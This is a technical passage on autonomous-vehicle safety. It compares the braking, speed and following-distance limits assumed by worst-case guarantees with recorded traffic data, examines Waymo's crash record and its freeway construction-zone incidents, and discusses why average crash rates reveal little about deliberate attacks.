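Recorded traffic gives some idea of how often people break the limits that worst-case guarantees assume. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) analysed four datasets, three recorded by sensors on cars and one by drones. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured speeds and following distances in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) examined one German and one Chinese merging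 area in the INTERACTION dataset.

| Limit | Recorded traffic | Share that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking of at most 6 m/s² | DeepUrban (drones) | 0.00% of road users |
| Acceleration and braking of at most 6 m/s² | nuPlan (car sensors) | 1.0–1.3% of road users |
| Acceleration and braking of at most 6 m/s² | Lyft, Argoverse 2 (car sensors) | 9.5–11.7% of road users |
| No crossing of solid lines | DeepUrban | 0.04% of road users |
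| No crossing of solid lines | nuPlan, Lyft, Argoverse 2 | 0.15–1.8% of road users |
| Speed limit | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Under 40% of cases |
| Three-second gap to the car ahead | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Under 50% of drivers |
| Safe distance to the car ahead | INTERACTION | 8% of the time (Germany), 4% (China) |
| Safe distance to the car behind after a lane change | INTERACTION | About 25% of lane changes |

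The acceleration figures differ so much mainly because of measurement noise. In the Lyft data, some vehicles appear to travel at almost 100 metres per second (360 km/h). Kurenkov and colleagues consider the drone measurements the most precise. DeepUrban contains 909,507 road users, so a rate that rounds to 0.00 per cent means at most about 45 of them. Braking harder than 6 m/s² therefore seems very rare in ordinary city traffic, and the 8 m/s² assumed for the front car in the RSS example looks more than high enough. But a limit on braking matters most in an emergency, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergencies.

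The noise is also a problem for planners, because self-driving cars, too, observe other road users through car-mounted sensors. If a planner widened a road user's reachable set whenever their acceleration appeared to exceed 6 m/s², it would do so for about one road user in ten with measurements as noisy as Lyft's. The car would then drive more cautiously around people who had done nothing unusual.

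Drivers break rules of conduct far more often than they approach physical limits. Pek and Althoff's guarantee excludes a driver who cuts the ego vehicle off, and under RSS that driver is to blame for the crash. Yet at the two merging areas Esterle and colleagues studied, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. The rate is probably lower elsewhere, because merging traffic is dense. It also depends on how they defined a safe distance, which used assumed braking rates and a one-second reaction time. Most of these lane changes presumably ended harmlessly because nobody had to brake hard. Still, a robotaxi could meet such lane changes every day, and a proof that excludes them offers no guarantee when they happen.

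Allowing for speeding also enlarges the reachable sets. Bogdoll and colleagues left out cars travelling below 80 per cent of the limit, to exclude queues and parked cars. Few of the rest exceeded the limit by more than a third. In the earlier example, the far end of the hatchback's set after two seconds is at 32.5 metres if the car is assumed to keep to 60 km/h, and at 39 metres if it may drive at 80 km/h. The extra 6.5 metres matters little when the hatchback is pulling away, but it could determine whether the ego vehicle can safely turn across the path of an oncoming car.

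### Limits taken from calm traffic

Designers can also set limits from recorded traffic, but the limits then depend heavily on how much traffic they record and where. Certad and colleagues followed the method of IEEE 2846, using almost three hours of drone footage of 1,124 vehicles on a university campus in Aachen. For each situation, they took the most extreme value as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s².

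That value would be dangerous on a faster road. In the car-following example, with both cars at 20 metres per second, an assumed limit of 2 m/s² reduces the required gap from 56.5 to about 6 metres, even with Koopman and colleagues' correction for a front car that brakes more gently. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it about 1.1 seconds later, at a relative speed of 10.4 metres per second (37 km/h).

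An observed maximum is a weak limit. If the next case is exchangeable with the 328 recorded ones, it has a 1 in 329 chance of being the most extreme so far, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. A car that followed other vehicles 100 times a day would at first encounter a case beyond the limit about twice a week on average.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) offers a more explicit rule, which sets a minimum frequency for behaviour to count as "reasonably foreseeable". With a cut-off of once in ten hours of driving, the boundary for a braking vehicle ahead is an average deceleration of 2.34 m/s². The rule's advantage is that a regulator can see and dispute the cut-off. But an event that one car meets every ten hours is common across a fleet. If 444 cars each drove ten hours a day, they could together meet harder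 braking more than 400 times a day.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these breaches, Waymo reports that its robotaxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 per cent below the benchmark. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include more than guarantees that cover only collisions the ego vehicle causes.

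The comparison depends on adjusting for crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figures using a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, supports the direction of the result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

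This result holds even if some failures are correlated. Waymo's rate amounts to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's confidence intervals use a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent, and under that model chance would move the count by about 26 either way. If every crash had been one of a pair, like the two in Phoenix, chance would move it by about 37. The gap of about 841 crashes is far larger than either figure. The record is much weaker evidence about a fault that has not yet appeared and could affect hundreds of cars at once.

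Waymo's crash record also covers software that has since changed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), and Cruise's January release shows why it matters. Waymo uses the record as a check after deployment and has a separate process for deciding whether new software is safe enough.

### Construction zones on the freeway

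Crash statistics also miss failures that happen not to cause a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Neither incident caused a collision or injury, but on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". As Sataua reports, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

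Three cars in one closure look like another correlated failure, although the California DMV has not published a technical cause. The incidents also show that a fleet-wide update may not work the first time. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the company made corrections before gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. The DMV cited the recurrence as its reason for the ban, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

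Nobody could have taken much warning from the 82 per cent figure, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. Someone proving a planner safe might assume that lanes shown as open on the map are open, or that nobody walks on a freeway. Those assumptions are reasonable on the rest of the road, but they would be false inside a construction closure, with workers and equipment in the lanes.

### Why the average says little about attacks

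A crash record combines ordinary driving with whatever attacks took place:

crashes per mile = ordinary crashes per mile + (attacks per mile × chance that an attack causes a crash)

When attacks are rare, the last term is small even if every attack succeeds. Suppose Waymo's cars had met one extra attack every 10 million miles, and each had caused an injury crash. That would have added 27 crashes to the 182, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 80 per cent. A car that crashed in every attack could therefore have almost the same record as one that resisted them all.

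The frequency of attacks can also depend on how badly the planner handles them. Ordinary drivers don't brake harder because a robotaxi handles hard braking badly, but an attacker has a reason to repeat whatever works. A low past rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting the rate after someone publishes an effective method.

People have interfered with driverless cars on public roads, though the cases documented here are cruder than the attacks in research papers. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that a crowd in San Francisco vandalised a Waymo car and set it on fire with a firework in February 2024. Sataua links to an August 2026 Fortune story about a San Francisco prankster who got 50 Waymo cars ordered onto the same street. Neither case is evidence of an attack on a predictor or sensor. A collision guarantee would not cover the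 harm in either case, because neither the fire nor the congestion required a collision.

Subtler interference would be hard to find in the statistics. If a driver drifted towards the lane marking to make a robotaxi brake, and the car behind hit the robotaxi, the collision would be recorded as an ordinary front-to-rear crash. Such crashes make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes. There is no reason to think that many of them were caused deliberately, but the crash category alone cannot show whether they were.

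Researchers have used a laser to hide objects from a moving car's lidar, and a projected pattern to trigger emergency braking. They carried out both attacks on real vehicles, under conditions they had arranged. The results help to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it, but not how often anyone will attempt one on a public road.
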